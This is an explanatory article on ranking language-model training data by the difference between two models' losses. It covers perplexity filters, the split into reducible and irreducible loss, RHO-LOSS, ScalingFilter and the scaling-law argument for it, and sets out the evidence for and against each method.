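# Scoring training data by the loss gap between two models

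## What is a loss gap between two models?

A loss gap is the difference between two language models' prediction errors on the same text. To score training data, researchers run both models on every candidate document and subtract one model's error from the other's. They use the result to decide which documents to keep and which to train on first.

Scores like this matter because the web holds far more text than most developers can afford to train on. Much of the text they choose from comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's ongoing series of web snapshots. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a version with 240 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). DCLM-Baseline, a standard cleaning recipe, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl. There is too much text for people to read, so developers use automatic scores to choose what to keep.

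### Loss and perplexity

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added, the model runs again on the longer text and gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17 and "our" 0.04.

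Scoring an existing text works the same way, except that the model doesn't get to choose any words. It receives the real text, and at each position the researcher looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

Here T is the number of tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. Suppose the text continues "all the". The two probabilities are 0.44 and 0.77, their negative logarithms are 0.82 and 0.26, and the loss is the average, 0.54. If the text continues "all our", the second probability drops to 0.04, its negative logarithm rises to 3.22, and the loss becomes 2.02.

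Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is 1.7 for "all the" and 7.5 for "all our", and it can be read as the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between at each step. Because the exponential increases with its input, sorting documents by loss or by perplexity gives the same order.

A loss of zero means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that Mohri and colleagues used. Their best model, which had a billion parameters and was trained on a small sample of raw web text, had an average loss of 3.37 over three collections of held-out text. So a loss near 3 is ordinary for a small model on prose, and a loss near 8 means that the model can barely predict the next token.

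### Filtering with one model

The simplest perplexity filter uses a single model to compute the perplexity of every document, then removes those with the highest. This should catch garbled text, spam and broken web pages, on the assumption that they are hard to predict.

It does flag them. But perplexity measures predictability, which is only loosely related to data quality. Data quality here means how much training on a document helps the finished model on the kind of text it is meant for. Perplexity can be a poor guide to quality for both very predictable and very unpredictable documents.

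Some text gets a very low loss because it has little in it, such as a cookie notice or a page that repeats one line forty times. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, criticise single-model perplexity for favouring simple and repetitive content that adds little to what a model learns. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested which perplexity range is best to keep. They took 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already been through ordinary rule-based cleaning, ranked the text by perplexity, and trained new models on the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking, keeping between 10% and 70% of the data each time. The middle was the best part to keep, and the lowest part never was. A model trained on only the middle half had a test perplexity 0.97% better than a model trained on all the data, which is a small gain.

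Some practitioners therefore drop examples at both extremes of perplexity. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on training models to complete code, drops the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity, as already learned by the model, and the 5% with the highest, as more likely to contain errors. It also builds a separate filtered set for each family of models, because an example's perplexity depends on the model as well as the text.

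The high end has the opposite problem. Noise and rare facts are both hard to predict, so you can't distinguish them by a single loss. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found this in *POINTS* while training a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. They computed the perplexity of the captions in five million image-caption pairs and trained on the million pairs with the lowest values. The captions in the highest-perplexity fifth were written no worse than those in the lowest, but they contained obscure information, such as version numbers of games and factory serial numbers of computers.

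In their case throwing it out did no harm. The model that learned from the selected million scored 59.6 on average over eight benchmarks, against 59.0 for the full five million. Liu and colleagues suggest that in so small a set an obscure fact seldom turns up more than once, so that for training purposes it might as well be noise. That seems plausible for serial numbers. It is less comforting for a larger training run, where a rare fact might recur often enough for the model to learn it, and Liu and colleagues grant that more world knowledge can help a model generalise. (The 0.6 points are also hard to credit to perplexity alone. They compared the selected million with the full set and not with a random million, and going up from five million to twenty million had already lowered the score slightly.)

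The results for ordinary text are mixed too. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tried perplexity filtering on two web collections, the fairly thoroughly cleaned C4 and the noisier OSCAR. They kept the quarter of each with the lowest perplexity and trained models of 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters, repeating the filtered text until each model had seen as many tokens as its unfiltered counterpart. The score is an average over 19 language tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect performance.

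| Collection | Model size | All data | Lowest-perplexity quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 billion | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| C4 | 4.2 billion | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| OSCAR | 2.8 billion | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| OSCAR | 4.2 billion | 21.4 | 23.3 |

The filter did nothing for the smaller model on C4 and improved the larger one by three points. Each unfiltered figure is an average of five training runs, while each filtered figure comes from one, so gains of a point or less are weak evidence that the filter helped.

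These figures seem to conflict with those of Marion and colleagues, since here the *lowest* quarter did well. On C4 with the larger model it even beat the middle half, 25.3 to 24.0. The scoring model probably explains the difference. Marion and colleagues got their best ranking from a neural network with 52 billion parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues used a far cruder model, which predicts each token from the four before it and was trained only on the introductions of Wikipedia articles. A low loss under such a model is more a sign that text reads like an encyclopedia than that it repeats itself. The results on individual tasks fit this interpretation. In all four comparisons the filter raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and lowered it on PIQA, which tests everyday physical know-how. A single model's loss depends on what that model was trained on, so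 filtering by that loss favors text similar to its training data.

Filtering too strictly can make a model worse. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, notes that training on an earlier perplexity-filtered crawl had given worse results on some tasks than training on the unfiltered crawl. Gao's own experiment instead scored pages with a small classifier that rated how much they resembled a collection of better web text, then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text filtered at different levels of strictness. As the share of discarded pages grew, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy stops tracking its target once people optimise hard against it.

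It is also doubtful whether one should discard any data at all. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered Common Crawl beat all five filters they tried when they used a sample of 670 million tokens, enough passes over the data and a model of at least 330 million parameters. Even adding documents with their words shuffled helped. None of the five was a perplexity filter, and developers without that much computation still have to choose which data to use. But the result does mean that what counts as noise depends partly on the model being trained.

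### Subtracting one loss from another

A loss gap brings in a second model. One of the pair is the reference model, which researchers expect to predict the wanted kind of text better. The other is the comparison model: a smaller model, a more general one, or the very model that they are training. For any document,

loss gap = comparison model's loss − reference model's loss

Reversing the order of subtraction changes only the gap's sign. With the order used here, a high gap means the reference model predicts the document better, a gap near zero means the two models do about equally well, and a negative gap means the comparison model does better.

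Each loss is an average of logarithms, so the loss gap is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the gap is 0.6, the reference model gave each token, on a geometric average, about 1.8 times the probability that the comparison model gave it, because the exponential of 0.6 is about 1.8. Li and colleagues compute this ratio directly by dividing the smaller model's perplexity by the larger one's, and call it the quality factor. It is the exponential of the loss gap, so it sorts documents in the same order.

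The loss gap is easiest to interpret when the two models share a tokenizer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that perplexity depends on the number of tokens in a text, so it is hard to compare across models with very different tokenizers. If the comparison model splits a page into 900 tokens and the reference model splits it into 1,200, part of the gap comes only from the difference in token counts.

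The two models can differ in three main ways:

- In size: Li and colleagues scored web pages with two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that have 124 million and 774 million parameters and learned from the same data.
- In training data: the comparison model has learned from general text, and the reference model from a chosen sample of the kind of text that the finished model should handle.
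- In moment of training: both are the same model, caught earlier and later, for instance before and after a short round of extra training on test data.

### Four texts with invented numbers

The following example, with invented numbers, shows what the subtraction changes. The comparison model is smaller than the reference model.

| Text | Smaller model's loss | Larger model's loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
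| Boilerplate (a cookie notice) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Random string of letters | 8.00 | 7.95 | 0.05 |
| Clear textbook passage | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Famous poem, memorised by the larger model | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

The cookie notice has the lowest loss under the larger model, followed by the poem, the textbook passage and the random string. A filter that used this loss alone and kept the better-predicted half would keep the cookie notice and drop the textbook passage. With the smaller model's loss, the textbook passage moves up to second place, but the cookie notice still comes first. Dropping the texts with the lowest and highest losses would work here, because it would remove the cookie notice and the random string. In a real collection, someone has to guess where to set the cutoffs, and a page full of rare facts may have nearly the same loss as a random string.

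The gap is small for both very predictable and very unpredictable text, so nobody has to decide in advance which loss values are good. The cookie notice scores 0.05 because both models already predict it almost perfectly. The random string also scores 0.05 because neither model can predict it, and a larger one would do no better. Nearly all of the string's loss is irreducible, meaning that no learning can remove it. The textbook passage scores 0.6 because it contains something that a larger model can learn and a smaller one can learn only partly.

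The subtraction has to use losses, not perplexities. The random string has perplexities of about 2,981 and 2,836 under the two models, a difference of 145, while the textbook passage has about 20 and 11, a difference of 9. Ranking by the difference in perplexity would put the random string far ahead. Dividing the perplexities avoids this because it gives the same ranking as subtracting the losses.

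The poem has by far the highest gap, at 2.7, which is four and a half times that of the textbook passage. A filter that selects the documents with the largest gaps would therefore select the poem first, which would be a false positive. The gap is large because the larger model memorized the poem from many copies in its training data, while the smaller model did not and predicts it as it would any unfamiliar verse. Training on the poem would mostly teach the next model to recite it, which would help very little with other text, whereas what a model learns from the textbook passage is likely to help with other textbooks.

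The gap alone can't separate the two cases, because the larger model does better in both. The larger model's own loss gives a hint. If its loss is 2.4 on plain explanatory prose but 0.5 on verse, the loss on verse is suspiciously low, close to its loss on a cookie notice.

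## Why can a gap say more than one model's loss?

A high loss from one model can mean that a text is noise or that the model could still learn to predict it, and researchers have treated high-loss examples in opposite ways. Some training methods concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that the model has the most left to learn from them. The "small-loss trick", which *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) applies to a noisy text collection, discards those examples on the assumption that a high loss points to a wrong label. Subtracting a second model's loss is a way to tell which assumption fits a given example.

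### The two parts of a loss

Suppose that at some point in a text only two words can come next, each with probability 0.5. The best possible model gives each word 0.5, so its loss there is −log 0.5 = 0.69 whichever word comes. No training can lower that, so the 0.69 is irreducible. A weaker model gives each of the two words 0.25 and puts the other half of its probability on words that can't occur, so its loss is 1.39. Of this, 0.69 is irreducible, and the rest is reducible because the model could remove it by learning which words are possible.

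In general, if p is the true probability of the next token and q is the model's probability for it,

−log q = −log p + log(p/q)

The first term is the irreducible part and the second is the reducible part. (On a single token the reducible part can be negative, since a model can give the actual word more than its true probability. Averaged over all the words that might come, it can't fall below zero.)

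The irreducible term depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model. Subtracting one model's loss from another's cancels it:

loss gap = comparison model's reducible part − reference model's reducible part

With a perfect reference model, the gap would equal the amount by which the comparison model could still reduce its loss, but real reference models aren't perfect. If the reference model in the example gives each of the two words 0.4, its loss is 0.92 and the gap is 0.47, although the comparison model could improve by 0.69. The other 0.22 is learnable, but the reference model hasn't learned it either, so the subtraction removes it along with the noise. If neither model has learned anything about a subject, a good textbook on it gets a gap of about zero, the same as a random string.

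Nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text, so "irreducible" needs a working definition. In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning*, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) call a label noisy if the chosen kind of model couldn't predict it even with unlimited training data. By this definition, the amount of noise depends on the model, as the results of Mohri and colleagues also suggested.

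Statisticians call the two parts aleatoric uncertainty (from randomness) and epistemic uncertainty (from missing knowledge). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the spread of a model's predictions can't separate them by itself either. A textbook method separates them by measuring how much the predictions depend on the model's exact parameters, but according to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), nobody has a practical way to compute this exactly for models as large as language models. Comparing two models is a substitute that takes much less computation.

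### Telling missing knowledge from randomness

The loss gap between two models does pick out a real distinction, according to *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024). The paper contrasts two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one sensible continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be unsure after both, but more knowledge would help only with the first.

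They measure uncertainty by entropy, the spread of a model's probabilities over the possible next tokens, which is near zero when the model puts almost all the probability on one token. They take a token on which a small model has high entropy and run the same text through a much larger model. If the larger model's entropy is near zero, they attribute the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. If the larger model is unsure too, they attribute it to randomness, or at least something that looks like randomness.

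They tried this with Meta's 7- and 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models, on Wikipedia articles that appeared after the models' training data ended. The words that only the small model was uncertain about tended to be dates, people's names and technical vocabulary, which one would expect a better-informed reader to get right.

Ahdritz and colleagues then tested whether the small model contains any trace of the difference by training a linear classifier on its internal activations to predict whether the larger model would be confident. They used only tokens on which the small model's entropy lay in a narrow band, so that entropy alone would be a poor predictor. They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "confident" token above a random "unsure" one, where guessing gets 0.5. The classifier reached 0.94, compared with 0.54 for a cutoff on the small model's entropy. A classifier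 trained on Wikipedia text still reached 0.82 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer pages.

These results are for the easy version of the task, which leaves out tokens where the larger model is neither confident nor clearly unsure. With those tokens included, accuracy for one LLaMA pair dropped from the high 80s to about 75%. The classifier also transferred badly for a smaller pair of Pythia models, with an AUC of 0.67 on code.

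A more serious problem is that the labels come from the larger model, which can be wrong about what is random. Where the larger model also lacks a fact, the method counts the fact as randomness. Where it has memorised a passage, the method counts randomness as knowledge, the same error that the memorised poem causes for the loss gap. Ahdritz and colleagues used new Wikipedia articles to avoid memorised text, but someone sorting a web crawl can't be so selective. They also tried to write prompts whose correct label was known in advance, pairing questions that have one answer (who wrote this book?) with questions that have several (name a book by this author), but they couldn't get a varied enough set or get the models to behave as expected on it.

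### From held-out loss to a loss gap

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) turned the subtraction into a training method called RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection). The comparison model is the model in training, so its loss on an example changes as it learns. The reference model learns from held-out data, a sample of the same kind of data that the researchers set aside. Most of their experiments train image classifiers, where an example is an image with a label and the loss is −log of the probability the model gives that label. For a language model, the preceding text replaces the image and the next token replaces the label.

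At every step the method scores a large random batch of examples, typically 320, and trains on the 32 with the highest scores. Earlier methods of this kind scored examples by how much they would lower the loss on the training data. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to lower the loss on held-out data, because that better reflects how the model will do on new examples.

The direct way to do this would be to train a copy of the model on each candidate in turn, measure the copy's held-out loss, and pick the candidate with the best result. That means hundreds of training runs for every step. Bayes' rule offers a way around it. In Bayesian terms, training on an example means conditioning on it. Write H for the labels of the held-out data and c for the label of the candidate, and take all the data that the model has already seen as given. Then

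p(H | c) / p(H) = p(c | H) / p(c)

The factor by which learning the candidate raises the probability of the held-out labels (the left side) always equals the factor by which learning the held-out labels raises the probability of the candidate (the right side). For example, suppose the model gives the held-out labels a probability of 0.2, and training on the candidate would raise this to 0.3, a factor of 1.5. If the model gives the candidate a probability of 0.4, training on the held-out data would raise that by the same factor, to 0.6.

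Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

fall in held-out loss from training on c = current loss on c − loss on c after also training on the held-out data

The right-hand side is a loss gap, which can be computed without training on the candidate. For ideal Bayesian models, this gap equals the benefit of training on the candidate for the held-out data, which is a much more definite meaning than "the reference model does better here". The derivation also assumes that seeing an input without its label doesn't change the predictions for other inputs, which holds for ordinary classifiers.

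### Three approximations

Neural networks can't do exact Bayesian conditioning, so Mindermann and colleagues approximate the score in three stages. To see how much each stage changes the ranking of examples, they computed a nearly exact score on an easy dataset of handwritten digits, using a group of five networks trained to convergence after every step. They then measured how closely the rankings from the more approximate scores matched the nearly exact one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

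- Ordinary training replaces Bayesian inference. A single network takes one training step per batch. The rank correlation with the nearly exact score was 0.76.
- The reference model learns from the held-out data only. According to the derivation it should also learn from everything that the comparison model has seen, so it would need an update at every step. Mindermann and colleagues instead train it once, compute its loss on every example and store the results. The correlation fell to 0.63.
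- The reference model is small. With a quarter of the parameters, the correlation fell to 0.51.

The score that is practical to compute only moderately resembles the ideal one. They differ partly because each version selects different data and so trains a different comparison model. The figures therefore somewhat overstate the error.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 20% of the labels corrupted, final accuracy was 88.6% with a frozen reference model and 86.1% when the reference model kept learning from the selected data. Mindermann and colleagues give two reasons. When both models learn a little from a mislabelled photo, the gap between them stays large and the method picks the photo again, whereas the gap shrinks if the reference model is frozen. The selected data is also suited to the other model's weaknesses, so learning from it can make the reference model worse at everything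 else.

The frozen reference model's loss is called the "irreducible holdout loss". The name is a little misleading, because this loss also includes whatever the model has failed to learn.

### Why redundant, noisy and irrelevant examples score low

A redundant example is one that the comparison model has already learned. Its loss under that model is near zero, and the gap can't be larger than that loss because the reference model's loss can't be negative. If the comparison model later forgets the example, the example's loss and score rise again.

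A noisy example has a wrong or arbitrary label. Nothing in the held-out data helps a model predict that label, so the loss is high under both models and the gap is small, as with a random string.

An irrelevant example is an outlier, unlike most of the data the finished model will be used on. The comparison model may have a high loss on it, but the held-out data contains few similar examples, so the reference model never learned to predict it and the gap is again small. Unlike an example with a wrong label, an outlier can be learned, and it scores low only because the reference model's training data lacks examples like it. This makes the gap an imperfect measure of what is learnable, but it helps here, provided that the held-out data resembles the data the finished model will be used on.

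Both losses in the gap are necessary. Mindermann and colleagues compared selecting data by the gap with selecting it by high loss under the model in training, and by low loss under the reference model. The figures are final test accuracies in per cent. Clothing-1M contains over a million clothing photos from the web, with many unreliable labels, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

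| Dataset | Random choice | High loss, model in training | Low loss, reference model | High loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 48 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 85 | 28 | 62 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 43 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 50 | 4 | 43 | 60 |

Selecting examples with high loss worked well on clean CIFAR-10 but collapsed when a tenth of the labels were wrong. Selecting examples with low loss under the reference model avoids wrong labels, but it keeps returning easy examples that the model being trained has already learned.

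The CIFAR comparison somewhat favors RHO-LOSS, because its reference model trained on half of the training images, which the other methods never saw. Mindermann and colleagues also ran a fairer version, in which two reference models each learned from one half of the training set and scored the other half, while random selection had the whole set. The lead in accuracy shrank, with RHO-LOSS reaching 92.2% against 90.8% for random selection on CIFAR-10, and 68.1% against 67.8% on CIFAR-100. The gain in speed remained large on CIFAR-10, where RHO-LOSS needed 47 passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy and random selection needed 177.

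The score also has to change during training. According to *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a model at first lacks knowledge about all examples roughly equally, so the least noisy ones are the best to learn from. Later, it should turn to the examples it still knows least about. The paper also finds that both noise and lack of knowledge differ greatly from one token to the next. Rho-1, a 2024 method for language models, computes the gap for individual tokens.

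### A strong result with a weak reference model

On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS reached the same accuracy as random selection in 18 times fewer training steps, averaged over five network designs. Its final accuracy was 72%, against 70% for random selection. The reference model reached only 62%. It was trained on a tenth of the data, in 37 times fewer steps than each model it helped to train, and Mindermann and colleagues reused it for all 40 training runs.

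A model with 62% accuracy can guide another to 72% because the method uses the scores only to rank examples. If the reference model's loss is too high by the same amount on every example, all the gaps shrink by that amount and the order stays the same. Gaps can therefore turn negative without doing any harm. The reference model only needs to have a higher loss on bad examples than on good ones, which is much easier than being accurate. Even a poor classifier can learn that a photo of a coat usually isn't labeled "socks", and no classifier, however good, can predict a label that somebody assigned by mistake. Redundant examples get small gaps because the comparison model's own loss on them is already low.

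The smaller experiments are consistent with this explanation. One reference network had 21 times fewer parameters than the model in training and an accuracy 11.5 points lower on CIFAR-10, but it sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one. It also ranked mislabelled images low.

The argument fails if the reference model is much weaker on some kinds of text than on others. Suppose it predicts ordinary prose tolerably well but mathematical proofs very badly. Its loss on proofs is then high, the gap is small or negative, and the method leaves out proofs even if the comparison model could learn a lot from them. Mindermann and colleagues raise a similar worry about data on minority groups. Their method might favour such data, because a model learns about the majority faster, or neglect it, because such data has little effect on the held-out loss.

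Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, apply the idea of a reference model to reinforcement learning. There, an agent repeatedly learns from a store of its own past moves, and a common rule replays the moves with the highest loss, but some of those losses are high only because the environment is random. There is no natural held-out set, so they use an older copy of the network, which many such agents already keep for stability, as the reference model. On four groups of benchmarks, this did better than replaying by loss alone. However, a move that neither copy has learned gets a low score even if it is learnable. The method partly makes up for this by giving every new move the highest priority when it enters the store.

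### High loss alone on noisy data

High-loss selection also fails outside the RHO-LOSS test conditions in the table. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) gave a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels and counted how often different methods used each image. The loss-driven methods repeatedly selected a small group of mislabelled images, whose loss stayed high because the model couldn't fit them.

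Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which and When to Admit*, found much the same when fine-tuning small language models (training them further on a narrower set of examples). Their pool mixed seven sources, including mathematics problems, dialogue and summaries, and about 40% of the examples were of degraded quality. They selected half of the examples by different rules and measured how much better each resulting model fitted the pool than a model trained without selection. Random selection improved the fit by 0.0160, while selecting by high loss worsened it by 0.0055. On a clean pool with the same mixture of tasks, selecting by high loss improved the fit by 0.0006.

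Cao and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the failure is specific to noise. On the clean pool, high-loss selection no longer did harm, but random choice still gave +0.0166, so about three quarters of the shortfall against random choice remained.

Another of their measurements suggests why. In the noisy pool, 91% of the school mathematics and science questions had a loss below the median, so keeping the half with the highest loss removes nearly all of them. Such questions tend to have definite answers, while an open-ended reply could go in many directions and so has a higher irreducible loss even when it is well written. Selecting for high loss therefore favors unpredictable kinds of text, whether or not the data contains errors. A loss gap should correct for this, since the same unpredictability affects both models' losses, but Cao and colleagues didn't test one. Their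 method compares the direction in which each example would push the model.

### Language models under a fixed budget

RHO-LOSS's speedups are measured in training steps, but each step takes more computation because the method scores ten examples for every one it trains on. Scoring an example needs only a forward pass (running the model without updating it), which takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring takes over three times as much computation as training. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS still used 2.7 times less arithmetic, including the arithmetic for the reference model. Mindermann and colleagues assume that spare machines can do the scoring in parallel, in which case counting steps makes sense.

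Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested RHO-LOSS without spare machines. They trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card. They counted the time RHO-LOSS spent scoring batches, but not the six hours spent training its reference model on held-out text. After 24 hours on the C4 web text, the loss on new text was 2.10 with random selection and 2.16 with RHO-LOSS. RHO-LOSS didn't beat random selection on either of two other text collections. After 12 hours, the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 77.8 with random selection and 76.5 with RHO-LOSS.

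Some of that is due to the time spent scoring, which leaves RHO-LOSS with fewer updates in the same period. So Kaddour and colleagues also ran the 12-hour test without counting scoring time, which gave both methods the same number of updates. The RHO-LOSS run then took about 5.3 times as long. Its loss on new text was slightly better than with random text, 2.19 against 2.21, and its GLUE score was slightly worse, 77.2 against 77.8. This result is more damaging to RHO-LOSS than the one with the full budget, because faster hardware or spare machines wouldn't change it.

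The two sets of results can both be right. On Clothing-1M the labels are often wrong and the model sees the same photos many times, so random selection wastes most of its steps on errors and on photos the model already knows. Kaddour and colleagues' BERT saw less than one full pass of C4, and text has no wrong labels in the same sense. Each of their examples was also a stretch of 128 tokens. If most stretches mix a few learnable tokens with many predictable or random ones, their average gaps will be too similar to rank usefully. This last explanation is a guess, since Kaddour and colleagues didn't report how much the gaps varied.

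Their experiment doesn't show that a loss gap is useless for text, because the reference model had learned from the same kind of text as the model in training. The gap could therefore select only for learnability, not for any particular kind of text.

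## What does it show when a larger model predicts a text much better than a smaller one?

When two models share a design and training data, size is the main remaining explanation for a loss gap between them. A high gap then means that the larger model learned something the smaller one had too few parameters to learn. By the argument of the previous section, that makes the text learnable. It doesn't show that the text is worth learning, and the developers of several filters have tried to show that it is.

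### ScalingFilter

Li and colleagues rank documents by their quality factor, which is the perplexity of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model divided by that of the 774-million-parameter one, and keep the top share (top-k selection). Of the four invented texts in the first section, the cookie notice and the random string each have a quality factor of 1.05, the textbook passage has 1.8 and the memorised poem has 14.9.

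They describe the method as reference-free because nobody has to pick a sample of good text for the filter to imitate. That is mostly fair, but both models learned from WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so those users' choices influenced what the models learned.

### From a scaling law to the loss gap

Li and colleagues justify the quality factor with a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs in order to predict the losses of runs they haven't done. The best-known form comes from the 2022 work on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model:

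L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss due to the model being too small, and B/D^β is the loss due to too little training. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from training runs.

Both GPT-2 models have the same D, so subtracting one loss from the other leaves only the size terms:

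loss gap = A/N_small^α − A/N_large^α

E cancels because it depends only on the text, and the data term cancels because both models trained on the same number of tokens. The gap depends on A, α and the two models' sizes.

The connection to quality depends on another exponent, a, which describes how best to use a larger computing budget. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the model size times the number of training tokens. For any budget C, the loss is lowest when the size term and the data term are in a fixed proportion, so N^α must grow in proportion to D^β. The best model size therefore grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). The published Chinchilla values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a = 0.45, so a developer with ten times the budget should train a model 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as many tokens.

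The argument then has three steps:

1. The developers of DeepSeek LLM, a Chinese language model, found that a is higher for better training data.
2. If α + β stays the same, a higher a means a lower α.
3. If A stays the same too, a lower α means a larger loss gap between the two models.

Step 3 looks backwards at first, since a lower α means that loss falls more slowly as models grow. But it also makes the size term larger at every size, which leaves more loss for the extra parameters to remove. (This holds as long as α is above about 0.05 for models of GPT-2's size, and fitted values are far above that.) With A = 406.4 from the Chinchilla work, the numbers are:

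| α | a | Size term, 124 million | Size term, 774 million | Loss gap | Quality factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 1.9 |

A small change in α nearly doubles the gap, so if the assumptions were right, the quality factor would be a sensitive measure.

### Problems with the derivation

The scaling law describes the average loss of models trained on a given dataset. The DeepSeek team varied the training data and fitted a separate exponent α for each dataset. ScalingFilter instead keeps the two models fixed and varies the document being scored. The law doesn't define an α for a single document, and a document's loss gap can be high for reasons the law doesn't cover, such as memorisation.

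Li and colleagues partly address this gap by measuring the average loss of GPT-2 models of several sizes on 10,000 documents from each of four collections: Wikipedia, OpenWebText, a set of books and unfiltered Common Crawl. Loss fell faster with model size on the first three, which people generally regard as better text, than on Common Crawl. This is more direct evidence than the derivation, but it concerns averages over whole collections. OpenWebText is also a public imitation of WebText, GPT-2's training data, so a larger GPT-2 may do well on it partly because it has seen the same pages.

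In the table, lowering α from 0.34 to 0.30 with A fixed also raises the size term for both models, by 0.80 for the smaller and 0.49 for the larger. Oddly, better text would then be harder for both to predict, unless its irreducible loss were lower by a similar amount. That is possible, but the derivation gives no reason to expect it.

The exponent a is also sensitive to how the law is fitted. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original Chinchilla results from a published plot and fitted the law again. They found that the original fit had stopped too early, and got A = 482, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. This raises a from 0.45 to 0.51, almost as much as the supposed difference in quality in the table, although the training runs and the data are the same. The predicted gap between the two GPT-2 sizes barely changes, from 0.33 to 0.35, because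 the sum of α and β also rose.

Even a careful fit leaves much uncertainty. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took results from four published sets of training runs and searched for all the parameter values that fitted them at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. The computation these fits predicted for reaching a given loss at larger scale varied by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs. Exponents from a handful of datasets, as in the DeepSeek comparison, deserve the same caution.

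### Does better data raise the exponent?

The first step of the argument rests on one comparison of three datasets. According to Li and colleagues, the DeepSeek team compared an early and a final version of its in-house data with OpenWebText2. The exponent a was highest for OpenWebText2 and lowest for the early version, which had the poorest quality.

A much larger test exists. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, built 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite the pages. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law for each dataset. If the DeepSeek observation were general, a should rise as the filters accumulate. It fell:

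| Training data | Fitted a |
|---|---|
| Perplexity filter only | 0.477 |
| Also without offensive pages | 0.299 |
| Also without badly formatted pages | 0.318 |
| Then only pages with a high PageRank | 0.336 |
| Or, instead, without exact duplicates | 0.309 |

According to the fitted curves, removing exact duplicates cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 100. By that standard the data got far better, but the exponent a hardly changed, from 0.318 to 0.309. Filtering by PageRank, a measure of how many other pages link to a page, didn't beat the unfiltered baseline, so that filter may not have improved the data.

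The study also gives evidence against the assumptions that α + β and A stay fixed as α varies. If α + β were fixed, α and β would have a rank correlation of −1, but across the filtered datasets it was −0.13. In the 12 filtered datasets for which Ardalani and colleagues list both exponents, the sum ranges from 0.53 to 0.63. A had a rank correlation of 0.88 with α, so datasets with a lower α tend to have a lower A. A lower α widens the loss gap, while a lower A narrows it. In the worked example, a fall in A from 406 to 211 would be enough to make the gap at α = 0.30 no larger than at α = 0.34, and A varies by a factor of six among the five datasets in the table.

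These fits also have weaknesses. Ardalani and colleagues measured loss mostly on text from outside the training distribution, and in 59% of the combinations of training and test data the standard fit gave an E below 0.1, which is implausibly low for human text. They developed a more stable fitting method and found the same broad trends. So the study gives little reason to think that a higher a generally indicates higher quality, though it doesn't prove that the DeepSeek observation was wrong for the DeepSeek data.

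ScalingFilter therefore lacks a convincing derivation. The simpler argument from the previous section still applies, since subtracting one model's loss from the other's removes whatever neither model can predict. Experiments are needed to determine how well the method works.

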